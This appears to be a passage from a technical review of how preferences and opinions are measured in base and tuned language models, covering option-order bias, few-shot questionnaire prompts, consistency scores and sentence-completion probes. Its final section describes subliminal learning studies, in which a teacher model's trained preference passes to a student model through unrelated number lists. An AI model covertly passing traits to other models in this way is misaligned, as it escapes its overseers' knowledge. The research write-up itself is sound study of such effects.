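In a separate experiment, each model filled in the whole census questionnaire, with its earlier answers included in the prompt for each new question. The researchers collected 100,000 questionnaires from each model except GPT-4, which completed 500. They then trained a classifier that distinguished the models' questionnaires from real census records with more than 90% accuracy. Because the earlier answers came from the model itself, any bias in the first few could carry over to the rest. Giving the model examples that a researcher has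 filled in is a different method and may work better.

### Order effects before and after chat training

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, studied order effects in the base and chat versions of Llama 2. They asked 271 survey questions with the options in the original and the reversed order, sampled 50 answers to each question in each order, and scored how the answers shifted. A positive score means answers shifted towards options near the start of the list, as human answers often do.

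| Size of Llama 2 | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +24.9 | −9.8 |
| 13 billion parameters | +45.8 | −9.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | +5.1 | −0.5 |

In the two smaller sizes, chat training reversed the direction of the effect. A researcher who used only one order could have mistaken this reversal for a change of opinion. At 70 billion parameters, the base model's effect was small, and the chat model's was not statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar amounts of A-bias in base and tuned models, so the reversal may not extend beyond Llama 2 or this set of questions.

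These models are now several generations old, but *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models continue to have considerably less position bias on multiple-choice tasks. Solved examples can still add bias, as they did with GPT-3. Five examples from one widely used collection reduced the bias of most models but increased that of DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models.

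### Numbered options in newer base models

Before training their three base models with mixed opinions, Liu and colleagues recorded how the models answered questions from the American Trends Panel. They used questions on which the majorities of two groups gave opposing answers. The groups differed by political party, education or religion, and the researchers split the questions for each comparison into two sets.

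The researchers numbered the options instead of lettering them. They prompted the model to choose only one and to answer "from 1 to" the number of options, then recorded the number with the highest logit. The table gives the percentage of questions on which this was option 1 for each of the two sets.

| Base model | Party (100 questions per set) | Education (78 per set) | Religion (52 per set) |
|---|---|---|---|
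| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 / 96.0 | 100 / 94.9 | 100 / 96.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.7 | 100 / 100 |

These percentages amount to 12 exceptions in 1,380 answers, 10 of them from Qwen. Liu and colleagues concluded that the outputs could not be interpreted as value preferences, because the models had not been trained to answer in this format. They excluded these outputs from their analysis.

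The study was right to leave them out, because its main measure counts how often a model picks each group's majority answer. A model that always picks option 1 will seem to agree more with Democrats than Republicans if the survey lists the Democrats' majority answer first more often, so its score reflects the order of the options.

This result is not comparable with the A-bias of the older models, although it looks more extreme. A model that gave option 1 a probability of 51% on every two-option question would score 100% in this table but have an A-bias of only about 0.01. The table doesn't show how strong the bias towards option 1 was, or whether it came from the number 1, which the prompt itself mentions, or from the option's position.

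### Whether the models have no preference or the test cannot find one

In the figures from Liu and colleagues, the content of the options almost never outweighed whatever favoured option 1, but these base models could still have preferences.

Suppose a model has a position effect of 2 towards option 1, in log-odds, and content effects that range from 1.5 towards option 1 to 1.5 towards option 2. The log-odds of option 1 then range from 3.5 down to 0.5, and its probability from 97% to 62%. Option 1 is the top answer to every question, so a table of top answers doesn't show that the model has clear leanings on many of them. Reversing the options and comparing the log-odds would reveal those leanings.

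The bias corrections described earlier uncovered hidden content of this kind in Buchanan and Foster's tuned Qwen3-14B. They also uncovered it in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three that Liu and colleagues used.

These examples show that a preference could be hidden in the same way, but not that one is. The best evidence for a lack of strong preferences comes from the largest base models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Gu and colleagues found, using school science questions, that Llama-3-70B can connect letters to options under a suitable prompt. Yet its averaged answers to opinion questions were close to even. For a model of this size, an inability to use letters is a less convincing explanation, and the even answers count against strong leanings on most of those questions, at least with that prompt.

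Later results from Liu and colleagues give indirect evidence about the smaller models. They fine-tuned the three base models on an equal mix of two groups' opinions, which taught the models to answer with a number without pushing them towards either group overall. On questions not covered in training, between 36% and 64% of the answers that matched either group's majority matched the first group's. A departure from 50% could reflect a leaning left over from pretraining, but the training would weaken such a leaning because it also taught the models to give each group's answer half the time. With only 52 to 100 questions in each set, some of the departures may be due to chance.

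A better test would include control questions in the same format as the opinion questions. For example, it could ask whether most people would rather find a wallet or lose one, with the options in both orders. If a base model picks the first option both times and the log-odds barely change, the prompt can't detect an obvious preference, so evenly split answers about politics mean very little. If the model gets the control questions right and still splits evenly on politics, the evidence for indifference is much stronger. Neither study reports such a control. The question about giving birth comes closest, and the base models' evenly split answers to it suggest that a lettered question with no solved examples can fail to detect knowledge of well-known facts as well as preferences.

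## Filled-in questionnaires as few-shot examples

The lettered survey prompts contained no example questions with answers. Adding some should help a base model, but the example answers may also influence the model's answers. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* by taking the examples from questionnaires that real people had filled in.

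### Sixty answers from one politician

The questionnaires come from Smartvote, a Swiss service that asks election candidates for their positions so that voters can compare them. The researchers used the 2023 answers of 192 politicians who won seats in the national parliament. Each prompt shows one politician's answers to 60 policy questions, on subjects such as the retirement age, cannabis and nuclear power. A final question asks whether the politician agrees with a general statement, for example that innocent people need not worry about state security measures. The model has to predict whether the politician answered yes or no.

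There were seven such statements. Smartvote offers four possible answers to policy questions and a seven-point scale for the statements, so the researchers reduced both to yes or no and left out neutral answers to the statements. This gave 1,222 predictions per model.

They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 7B, as well as two tuned models, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-3.5. The base and tuned versions received the same prompt, including chat-template markers that only the tuned versions had been trained on.

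### Accuracy, bias and variability

For each politician i, the researchers add up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" and "no" among the ten likeliest next tokens. They then compute the share of "yes":

pᵢ = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The predicted answer is whichever of the two is more probable. Accuracy is the proportion of politicians for whom the prediction matches the real answer aᵢ, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

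accuracy = (number of correct predictions) / n

Bias is the model's average "yes" share minus the proportion of politicians who really said yes:

bias = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ

If 40% of the politicians agree with a statement and the model's average probability of agreement is 55%, the bias is +15 percentage points. A model can have zero bias and still predict every politician's answer wrong. Suppose half the politicians agree, and the model gives 51% probability to the wrong answer for each of them. Its accuracy is 0%, but its average probability of agreement is 50%, so its bias is 0.

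The third measure shows how much the bias changes when the researchers reword the target statement. They had GPT-3.5 write 50 paraphrases of each statement and computed the bias bₖ for each, using a tenth of the politicians to save computation. Variability is the standard deviation of these K values around their mean b̄:

variability = √( (1/K) Σₖ (bₖ − b̄)² )

The formula printed in the paper does not subtract the mean. But the reported values are too small to have come from that formula, so they must be ordinary standard deviations.

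### Why the answers come from real people

Any single prompt has a slant. Sixty answers from a Green politician should make agreement with environmental protection more likely, and 60 answers from a conservative should make it less likely. Averaging over politicians is meant to cancel these slants, and the justification is a basic rule of probability:

P(yes) = Σ_c P(c) × P(yes | c)

Here c is a complete set of 60 answers. If a model correctly predicts how people with each set of answers respond to the target, the average of its predictions over a representative sample equals the proportion who agree, and its bias is 0.

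The cancellation depends on the model using the answers correctly. Suppose a model ignores the content of the questions and repeats each politician's rate of saying yes. If the politicians said yes to 55% of the policy questions on average, the model would average 55% on every target. For a statement that 30% of them support, its bias would be +25 points, which would reflect which questions were in the questionnaire rather than an opinion about the statement.

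Zero bias also means only that a model's answers match those of Swiss members of parliament in 2023. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which uses the same questionnaire, counts 184 respondents from the six major parties, including 58 from the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), 41 from the Social Democrats and 21 from the Greens.

### What the examples change

Without examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the base models' ten most likely tokens, so the researchers could not compute a bias. With 60 examples, most of the probability moved to the two permitted answers. The base models' bias also varied much less across paraphrases than the tuned models' bias did. This table gives the standard deviations in percentage points.

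| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | – | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, tuned | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |

The middle column is a control in which the researchers kept the 60 questions but assigned "yes" and "no" at random. For the two Llama base models, random answers worked about as well as real ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that smaller models mainly use the examples to learn which answers are allowed. For the largest tuned model, the real answers made a clear difference.

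Random answers changed the bias itself, and in some cases reversed its direction. The 70B base model's bias on environmental protection was one that reversed. This is not surprising, because with real answers it was only +4.5 points, with a standard error of 3.8. But the control shows that two sets of examples can give similar stability and still produce different results.

### What the stability consists of

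A low standard deviation across paraphrases indicates consistency, but a model can be consistent because its answers depend little on the question. The clearest case is OLMo's base model, which had the lowest variability of any model, 1.9 points, and answered "no" to all 1,222 questions.

This constant "no" disappeared when the researchers shortened the questionnaire. One likely reason is that OLMo 7B was trained on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, and 60 questions with their markers probably exceed that. The figures reported for OLMo 7B are also inconsistent. Its bias is listed as −94.5 points on a statement that 88.9% of politicians supported, but even a model that never answers yes can't score below −88.9.

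Judging by averages alone, the 8B and 70B Llama base models look much like a model that gives the same prediction every time. The 70B base model's "yes" share averages 55.2% over all predictions, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, so most of its predictions are close to even. Its accuracy is 54.5%, compared with about 54% for answering yes to everything and 61.6% for always choosing the majority's answer to each statement. A model that returned 55.2% every time would have an average absolute bias of about 13 points, compared with 9.2 for the 70B base model and 12.8 for the 8B one.

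The table shows the results for individual statements, as percentages, for Llama 3.1 70B. The model's average "yes" share for each statement is the proportion of politicians who agreed plus the reported bias.

| Statement | Politicians who agreed | Base model's average "yes" | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The innocent need not fear state security measures | 45.4 | 53.6 | 26.5 | 71.9 |
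| A free market benefits everyone in the long term | 62.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 95.5 |
| The state should redistribute income and wealth | 47.7 | 51.1 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| A full-time parent at home is best for a child | 29.9 | 50.9 | 22.0 | 70.1 |
| Digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks | 88.9 | 65.4 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegration | 48.9 | 46.0 | 24.1 | 83.9 |
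| The environment needs more protection, even at a cost to growth | 52.0 | 56.5 | 77.4 | 88.7 |

The base model's answers depend on the statement. Its three highest averages are for the three statements that politicians supported most, in the same order, but its averages differ much less between statements than the politicians' do.

Accuracy was surprisingly low on the statements about state security, parenting and punishment, which conservatives are more likely to agree with. It was high on redistribution and the environment, where the left is more likely to agree. Giving every politician the same answer would score at least 45.4% on state security, but the base model scored 26.5%, so it must have distinguished between politicians and got most of them the wrong way round. The same is true of parenting and punishment. The 8B base model shows the same pattern, with 15% to 31% on the first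 three statements and 77% and 81% on the other two.

Copying would explain this. More than half of the 60 policy questions propose something that the Swiss left tends to support, such as a national minimum wage or a tax on large inheritances, so left-wing politicians probably said yes more often. A model that raises the probability of "yes" for people who have already said it many times would then be right about redistribution and wrong about punishment. Zhao and colleagues found a simple version of copying in GPT-3, which often repeated the example's answer when given only one example. Comparing each politician's number of earlier "yes" answers with the model's prediction could test this explanation.

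The base models also tend to answer "yes" in general. Five of the seven biases are positive at both model sizes, including those on the free market and redistribution, which usually appeal to opposite political camps.

Another reason for the low variability is that a change in percentage points depends on how extreme a model's probabilities are. If rewording a question raises a model's log-odds of "yes" from 0 to 0.4, its probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 60%. In a second model whose log-odds are all ten times as large, the same rewording raises the probability from 50% to 98%. Raising the second model's sampling temperature tenfold would divide its logits by 10 and make its probabilities the same as the first model's.

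The tuned 70B model's predictions had a standard deviation of 41.0 points, against 9.0 for the base version. As a rough correction, we can divide the variability across paraphrases by this spread. This gives 0.48 for the 70B base model and 0.35 for its tuned version, so the base model no longer looks more stable. The 8B base model is still more stable than its tuned version, at 0.20 against 0.43. Its predictions differ widely between politicians and statements but change little with the wording. This stability is real, but the pattern of accuracies suggests that much of it may come from copying.

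### Biases that changed direction after tuning

Tuning barely changed the average size of the 70B model's bias, from 9.2 to 9.4 points, but some individual biases changed sign. On whether a parent should stay at home, the bias went from +21.0 to −26.5 points in the 70B model and from +17.7 to −28.9 in the 8B model. On digitalisation, the 70B model's bias went from −23.5 to +0.9.

A change in the sign of the bias does not necessarily mean that the model changed its opinion. On parenting, the 70B base model's average "yes" share was 50.9%, which counts as positive bias only because few politicians agreed. After tuning, the average was 3.4%, so the model had moved from an even split to a nearly constant "no". On digitalisation, the average rose from 65% to 90%, so the model leaned towards "yes" both times.

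A reader who looks only for changes in the sign of the bias can also miss a real reversal. The 8B model's average answer on digitalisation fell from 62% to 16%, but its bias was negative both before and after. A study of preferences should therefore report the average answers as well as the biases.

Haller and colleagues also placed the biases on a scale from liberal to conservative, and only GPT-3.5 leaned consistently in one direction, which was liberal. Less accurate models tended to have larger biases, with a correlation of −0.63 between accuracy and absolute bias. Some of what the method records as bias is therefore a failure to predict the politicians' answers.

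Tuning generally improved those predictions. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 64.1% at 8B and from 54.5% to 83.9% at 70B. Other work, however, found that base models predicted people's choices better than tuned models did.

### The influence of the last example

The researchers also shuffled the 60 examples in six ways. Three of the new orders kept the original last example at the end, and three put a different one there. In further tests, they removed a quarter, half or three-quarters of the examples, again with and without the original last one. In both experiments, the last example strongly influenced the bias. Shortening the questionnaire seemed to have a larger effect than shuffling it, but the cause is unclear because removing examples changes both the prompt's length and its content.

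Averaging over politicians doesn't remove this influence, because in the main experiment every prompt ends with the same question. It asks whether Switzerland should return to strict neutrality and largely give up economic sanctions, a position associated with the SVP. If those who agreed were mostly SVP members, about two-thirds of the prompts ended in "no". Any influence from the last answer would then affect the averages for all seven statements.

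A tendency to switch away from the last answer could also explain the strange accuracies. A base model with this tendency would predict "no" for SVP members on punishment and "yes" for the left, which is the same pattern that copying would produce.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found components inside base models that could push the answer toward or away from recent labels. They studied how the models label a new sentence after seeing up to twelve labelled ones. Some attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, copy the labels of examples similar to the new sentence, giving more weight to later examples. Other heads work against the most recent label. When the researchers disabled those heads, the model favoured whichever label had come last.

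With all heads working, reordering the twelve examples left the average result unchanged, but it shifted the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the individual prompts, enough to turn an even split into 73% to 27%. A base model's answer after examples in one fixed order is therefore weak evidence of a preference, and an average over many random orders is much more reliable.

### How many examples a base model needs

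Sixty examples are probably far more than the format requires. In *Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models*, Karanikolopoulos (2026) gave five base models with 22 to 72 billion parameters questions with two numbered options. The models saw the options in both orders, after zero, one, three or five examples. The table shows how often two of the models chose the same option in both orders on WinoGrande, a difficult set of questions about what a sentence refers to.

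| Base model | No examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 15% | 52% | 59% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67% | 86% | 85% | 86.5% |

Most of the improvement came with the first example. Karanikolopoulos chose five examples, judging that the weakest model needed that many to follow the format.

The thesis also includes trivial items, such as whether the sky is blue or red, which are close to the control questions that the lettered surveys lacked. Without any examples, all five models chose the same option in both orders at least 95% of the time on these items, and their choice was nearly always right. Base models of this size can therefore use numbered options when the answer is obvious. Examples matter more when the model leans only slightly towards one option, as it may on many preference questions.

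Stable answers are still not always meaningful. After five examples, EuroLLM's stable answers on WinoGrande were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the five models, accuracy rose with the difference in probability between the two options, from 55–60% when the difference was smallest to nearly 100% when it was largest. This is a reason to report the size of the difference for preference questions, along with which option the model preferred.

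Evidence from tuned models indirectly supports using few examples. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five tuned models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few examples worked as well as or better than larger numbers. When the prompt had only one example, that example's label noticeably affected most models' accuracy.

### Examples that do not suggest an answer

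The examples should be on a subject unrelated to the question. For tests of social stereotypes, Karanikolopoulos wrote five examples on neutral topics with gender-neutral names, alternated the position of the correct option, and gave the same examples to base and tuned models. A researcher asking about drinks could use example questions about the weather or the days of the week.

Factual examples have correct answers, however, so after five of them a model may treat "Tea or coffee?" as another question with a correct answer. Examples about tastes avoid this problem but express somebody's tastes, as the politicians' answers do. Testing with both kinds would show whether the result depends on which kind is used.

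Alternating positions is also flawed because a model may continue the alternation, as in the earlier example with sea and mountains. Asking the question in both orders cancels this effect if it is equally strong each time, but randomizing the positions is a better precaution.

The answers in the examples also need to be balanced. In *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), six base models read eight labelled descriptions of animals and then labelled a ninth as a dog or a cat. With balanced examples, accuracy was 51% to 86%. When all eight examples had the same answer and it was wrong for the test item, accuracy fell to 12% or less. One example with the other answer raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last, but had no effect when placed first.

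Models are also less likely to give answers that don't appear in the examples. In Liu's test with four possible animals, leaving "dog" out of the examples' answers made it between 1.6 and 9.4 times less probable, even when it was correct. Letters, numbers and "yes" or "no" are easy to balance because every question uses the same few labels. Words such as "tea" and "coffee" are harder, since including them in the examples may suggest them and leaving them out may suppress them. Listing the options in the prompt might reduce the effect of leaving an answer out, but Liu did not do this.

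Balance matters in surveys too. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) found that accuracy in predicting how people travel changed significantly with the mix of answers in the examples. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) told its models that the examples only showed the format and not to follow their answers. This remedy relies on the model following instructions, so it is unlikely to help with a base model.

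For yes-or-no questions, a researcher can measure how much the example answers affect the model's answer by reversing them all and asking again. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" to "Do you like tea?" are 0.9 after one set of example answers and −0.5 after the reversed set. As with option order, half the difference, 0.7, is the effect of the examples. Half the sum, 0.2, is the log-odds with that effect removed, which corresponds to a "yes" share of 55%. Some of the 0.2 may come from a general tendency to answer "yes", so the researcher also has to ask whether the model dislikes tea.

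## Consistency of base models when value questions are reworded

In the Swiss study, the base models' answers may have been consistent because each prompt contained 60 examples. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found consistent answers with only one example. When they reworded questions about values, base models generally changed their answers less than tuned models did. This is the best-known evidence that base models answer consistently.

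### Questions, rewordings and models

The researchers had GPT-4 list controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, then write yes-or-no questions on each topic and several rewordings of each question. With translations, this produced 8,005 questions on 335 topics. The main comparisons use 28 controversial American topics in English, with 4.7 questions per topic and about five wordings per question. The researchers checked 657 of these rewordings and found three that changed the meaning.

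GPT-4 also labelled each answer as supporting or opposing the topic. On euthanasia, "yes" counts as support if the question is whether euthanasia should be legal, and as opposition if the question is whether people could misuse it. The researchers scored these stances instead of the words "yes" and "no".

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* measured two kinds of consistency. Paraphrase consistency compares the answers to different wordings of one question, and topic consistency compares the answers to different questions on one topic. Topic consistency is harder to interpret, since a person can think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal. An early version of the paper acknowledged that topic consistency "may not be a reasonable measure", because some topics have more closely related questions than others.

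The large models with both a base and a tuned version were Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B. The researchers used letter scoring and randomized the order of the options, but they asked each question only once, so they did not average over orders. They checked that the menu mass was high. The base models needed a solved example, which asked "Is this a question?" and gave the answer "yes". The example's subject is neutral, but "yes" is also one of the two permitted answers to most of the real questions.

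### How the researchers scored inconsistency

Each answer is a probability distribution over "supports" and "opposes". To compare two distributions P and Q, Moore and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

For a set of n answers, they found the central distribution C, which has the smallest average divergence from all of them. The inconsistency score is that average:

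D = (1/n) Σᵢ JS(C, Pᵢ)

The score is 0 if all the answers have the same probabilities. The paper gives a maximum of about 0.46 for two options, which a model reaches by switching between complete support and complete opposition. The printed formula gives 0.22 with natural logarithms. Taking the square root of each divergence gives 0.46, so the researchers probably did that, and the calculations below do the same.

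### Base models, tuned models and people

The researchers also recruited 165 people in the United States through an online job platform. Of these, 84 answered several questions about one topic, and 81 answered reworded questions. The table shows topic inconsistency on the American topics.

| Respondents | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
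| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The tuned model's average was about 60% higher than the base model's. Its scores also varied much more between topics, from about 0.4 on euthanasia to 0 on women's rights. The base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1 on the same topics, which the researchers describe as roughly equal consistency. The tuned model resembled the people more than the base model did in how its scores varied between topics.

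When questions were paraphrased, the base models were again more consistent than the tuned ones, apparently with the exception of Llama 3 70B. The paper contradicts itself about this model, but comparing its base and tuned versions suggests that inconsistency was about a third lower in the tuned version.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between models and people is unfair to the people. People could only answer yes or no, so every change of mind counted as a complete reversal. A model could change sides by moving from 55% to 45% support, which hardly raised its inconsistency score.

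### Why flat answers look consistent

The same problem affects comparisons between base and tuned models. Suppose two models answer several wordings of one question, and each model's probability of "supports" alternates between two values.

| Invented model | First wording | Second wording | Changes sides | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 55% | 45% | Every time | 0.04 |
| Firm supporter | 95% | 70% | Never | 0.12 |

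The first model has no steady position, and the second always supports the proposal. Yet the first is scored as about three times as consistent, because the score measures how far the probabilities move, not whether they cross 50%. The researchers chose this score to distinguish a model that is evenly split every time from one that switches between two certain answers. It is a reasonable measure of steadiness, but a low score is weak evidence that a model holds a value.

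Flat answers could also explain why the base model's inconsistency varied less between topics. A model that alternates between 95% and 5% support has an inconsistency score of 0.38. If its log-odds shrink to about a quarter of their size, it alternates between 67% and 33%, and its score falls to 0.12 even though it changes sides just as often. Shrinking the log-odds on every topic would bring all the scores closer to 0, lowering both the average and the differences between topics.

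The base model's average of 0.12 is too high for all its answers to have stayed between 45% and 55%, which rules out the most extreme version of this explanation. But the average fits both the firm supporter and a model that keeps switching between 67% and 33%.

The result for women's rights supports the explanation based on flat answers. The questions on this topic include whether women should receive equal pay for equal work, and "yes" is the supportive answer to all of them. A model with a steady view should therefore answer them consistently, and the tuned model's answers did not move (a score of 0). The base model's answers did move, although less than the tuned model's did on euthanasia. However, the base model may have been reproducing the range of opinions in its training text.

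A model that always gives the same answer, as OLMo did with "no" in the Swiss study, also scores perfectly on paraphrase consistency, because GPT-4 was instructed to reword each question without changing what "yes" would mean.

### What the paper's checks rule out

The researchers put the options in random order, so a strong position bias would have produced high inconsistency. The base model's low inconsistency scores therefore rule out such a bias.

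The base model could still have a weak order bias. Suppose a model has no view on any question but favours option A by 0.7 in log-odds, slightly less than in the tea and coffee example. If both orders come up equally often, its probability of "supports" will be 67% half the time and 33% the other half, and its inconsistency will be 0.12, the same as the base model's average. Moore and colleagues report an order bias only in smaller models, but a bias of this size is easier to miss than the ones they found.

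They also found that models had a significant bias towards "yes". Overall consistency changed little when they kept only the questions where "yes" meant support, which suggests that the bias had little effect on the topic scores. This check can't rule out an effect on the paraphrase scores, because a model that always says "yes" would look consistent across paraphrases with or without the removed questions.

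Topic consistency penalizes a model for giving every question the same answer only if "yes" means support in some questions and opposition in others. On euthanasia, "yes" means support in three questions and opposition in two, so a model that confidently says "yes" to everything gets nearly the maximum inconsistency score. On women's rights, the same model gets 0. The tuned Llama 3 shows the same contrast, so some of its variation between topics could come from how GPT-4 phrased the questions. Phrasing can't explain all the differences between topics, because sex education was among the most consistent topics overall even though "yes" supports it in two questions and opposes it in the other two.

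In the most relevant check, the researchers took only the more probable answer to each question and computed the entropy of these answers. This entropy is high if a model often changes sides, regardless of how confident it is in each answer. With this measure, the gap between people and models narrowed. The paper doesn't discuss whether the gap between base and tuned models also narrowed, which would directly test whether flat answers explain the result.

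### Measuring consistency and content together

Other measures of consistency would rank the two invented models differently. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses the share of prompt variants that give the most common answer. The firm supporter scores 100% on this measure, and the nearly even model scores 50%, the lowest possible score with two options. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) samples several answers to the same question and measures their entropy, so a model that splits evenly between the options counts as the least consistent. But a model that always says "yes" gets a perfect score on both measures.

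To detect constant answers, a study also has to measure how much the answers differ between questions. One way is to divide the variance in a model's answers into a part between questions and a part between wordings of the same question:

content share = between-question variance / (between-question variance + within-question variance)

Suppose model A's average support varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and rewording a question adds a standard deviation of 3 points. Its content share is 4/(4 + 9), or 31%. For model B, the standard deviations are 25 and 8 points, so its content share is 625/(625 + 64), or 91%. Model A's answers change less when a question is reworded, but differences between questions explain less than a third of their variation.

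The content share isn't enough on its own either. If all of model B's deviations from 50% were 100 times smaller, its share would still be 91%, although every answer would be almost exactly even. A study should therefore report the inconsistency score, the average entropy of the individual answers, and the content share together. High consistency would be evidence of a stable leaning if the answers are also clearly uneven and differ between questions.

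Some questions should also be asked in reverse, such as whether tea is worse than coffee instead of better, because a model may tend to answer "no" either way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, found that some models answered "yes" only 15–20% of the time when asked whether an action was wise. They still mostly answered "no" when the question was reversed, with "yes" at 9–26% in all but one case. Five rewordings in the original direction had not exposed this tendency, since the models' apparent caution kept the same sign in at least 15 of the 16 models.

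### Later findings

Moore and colleagues tested base models released by mid-2024, and newer ones may behave differently, especially if their pretraining included instructions and answers. Later studies have used other questions, so none is a direct replication.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) gives a real example of the problem with flat answers. It compared models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions about cause and effect across paraphrases of the same sentence. Most models with only pretraining had small shifts, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.15. But their rankings of the options were almost unrelated across paraphrases, with an average correlation below 0.2. The base model qwen-7b-base, by contrast, had a divergence above 0.5 but a ranking correlation above 0.7. Judged by divergence alone, it would have looked less stable than those models, even though it ranked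 the options more consistently.

There is also evidence that base models' answers to value questions depend on content. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared four base models with their tuned versions on the 40-item values questionnaire, presenting the answer scale in both directions. The researchers calculated the share of variance in a model's scores explained by the value each item was meant to measure. This measure resembles the content share, but it compares different items about the same value instead of paraphrases.

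| Questionnaire | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 42% | 61% |
| Items reworded to make the value less obvious | 45% | 45% |

Grouping the items at random would give 23% on average, so the base models did distinguish between values to some extent. On the original items, the tuned models were more coherent than the base models, the reverse of what Moore and colleagues found. This advantage disappeared when the wording made the value harder to recognise, so part of it may come from recognising what a questionnaire item is about. The evidence for this is limited because only four pairs of models were tested. The percentages also don't measure how strong the base models' leanings were.

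Rewording still affects later models even when a question has a correct answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found substantial changes between paraphrases, with random sampling turned off. Models that answer consistently when questions are reworded may still be inconsistent under other changes. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), most models gave acceptably consistent answers to reworded items about sexism, racism and morality but had severe difficulty when the answer options appeared in reverse order.

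Liu and colleagues tested the stability of their trained models' answers by trying to change them. In one test, they added a statement to the prompt attributing the opposite answer to some source. Models with similar final preferences differed in how easily their answers changed. Those that had acquired a clear preference in the first stage of training generally changed their answers less often than those that had been neutral at that stage. A similar test could help with base models, because an answer with a probability near 50% should be easy to push across 50% even if paraphrasing the question hardly changes that probability.

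## Favourite animals read from unfinished sentences

The surveys and value questions gave models answers to choose from, and many models favoured a letter, a position or the word "yes". An unfinished sentence such as "My favorite animal is the" avoids this problem. Tang and colleagues used 150 such openings to measure how strongly small base models favour one animal.

Tang and colleagues needed the measure to study subliminal learning, in which a preference passes from one model to another through unrelated data. In the basic experiment, researchers train a "teacher" model to favour dogs, for example, and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those lists and check whether it favours dogs too. Alex Cloud and colleagues had done this with chat models, which could answer questions about their favourite animal. Tang and colleagues used base models, so they had to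 replace those questions.

### From questions to openings

They rewrote the questions as first-person openings that stop just before the animal's name. Other examples are "The animal I admire most is the" and "If I could be any animal, I would choose the". An animal's score is the probability of its name as the next token, averaged over a set of 50 openings:

score(dog) = (1/50) Σₖ P(" dog" | opening k)

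Because the opening ends in "is the", the natural continuation is a bare singular noun such as "dog", so Tang and colleagues could read the probability of just one form of each animal's name. A chat model might reply "Dogs!", "a dog" or "I love dogs", and the researcher has to count every variant.

The token they read includes the space before the word, as in " dog", so the unfinished sentence must end at "the", without a trailing space. The tokenizer of the Pythia models, which they used most, encodes "bears" as one token with a leading space and as two without it.

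Reading the probability is also much more precise than sampling when the probability is low. An animal with a probability of 1% would come up about 10 times in 1,000 sampled continuations, with a standard error of about 3, which is too large to tell 1.0% from 1.2%. The next-token distribution gives the exact figure after one run per opening.

The researchers split the 150 openings into three sets of 50. They trained the teachers on the first, selected teachers with the second, and tested the students on the third. Without this separation, a teacher that had only memorised 50 sentences would appear to have a general preference. A language model wrote 100 of the openings, and the researchers checked that each kept the same general style and connotation, so the test sentences are new to the model but similar to the training sentences.

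### Low starting probabilities

Most of the experiments used versions of Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters. The versions differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. The researchers also used Pythia-410M and several OLMo models with about 1 billion parameters.

Of 98 candidate animals, 46 had single-token names. The researchers ranked these by their scores before any further training. For the Pythia models, they chose dog, cat, rabbit, pig, lion and elephant, all from the top 15. Starting probabilities ranged from 0.11% to 1.24% in the 160M models and reached 2.64% in Pythia-410M. For the OLMo models, they chose elephant and dog, with starting probabilities between 1.69% and 3.81%.

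These figures are low partly because the opening allows many other continuations, such as "the one that" or "the African elephant". A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean the model would choose another animal 99% of the time. Comparing the animals' scores with each other is more informative.

Dog was consistently among the top two animals in the Pythia models, but the rest of the ranking varied. The 160M versions share the same architecture and training text, so some of that variation must come from chance events in training. The order of the other animals in any one model is therefore weak evidence of what the training text favours.

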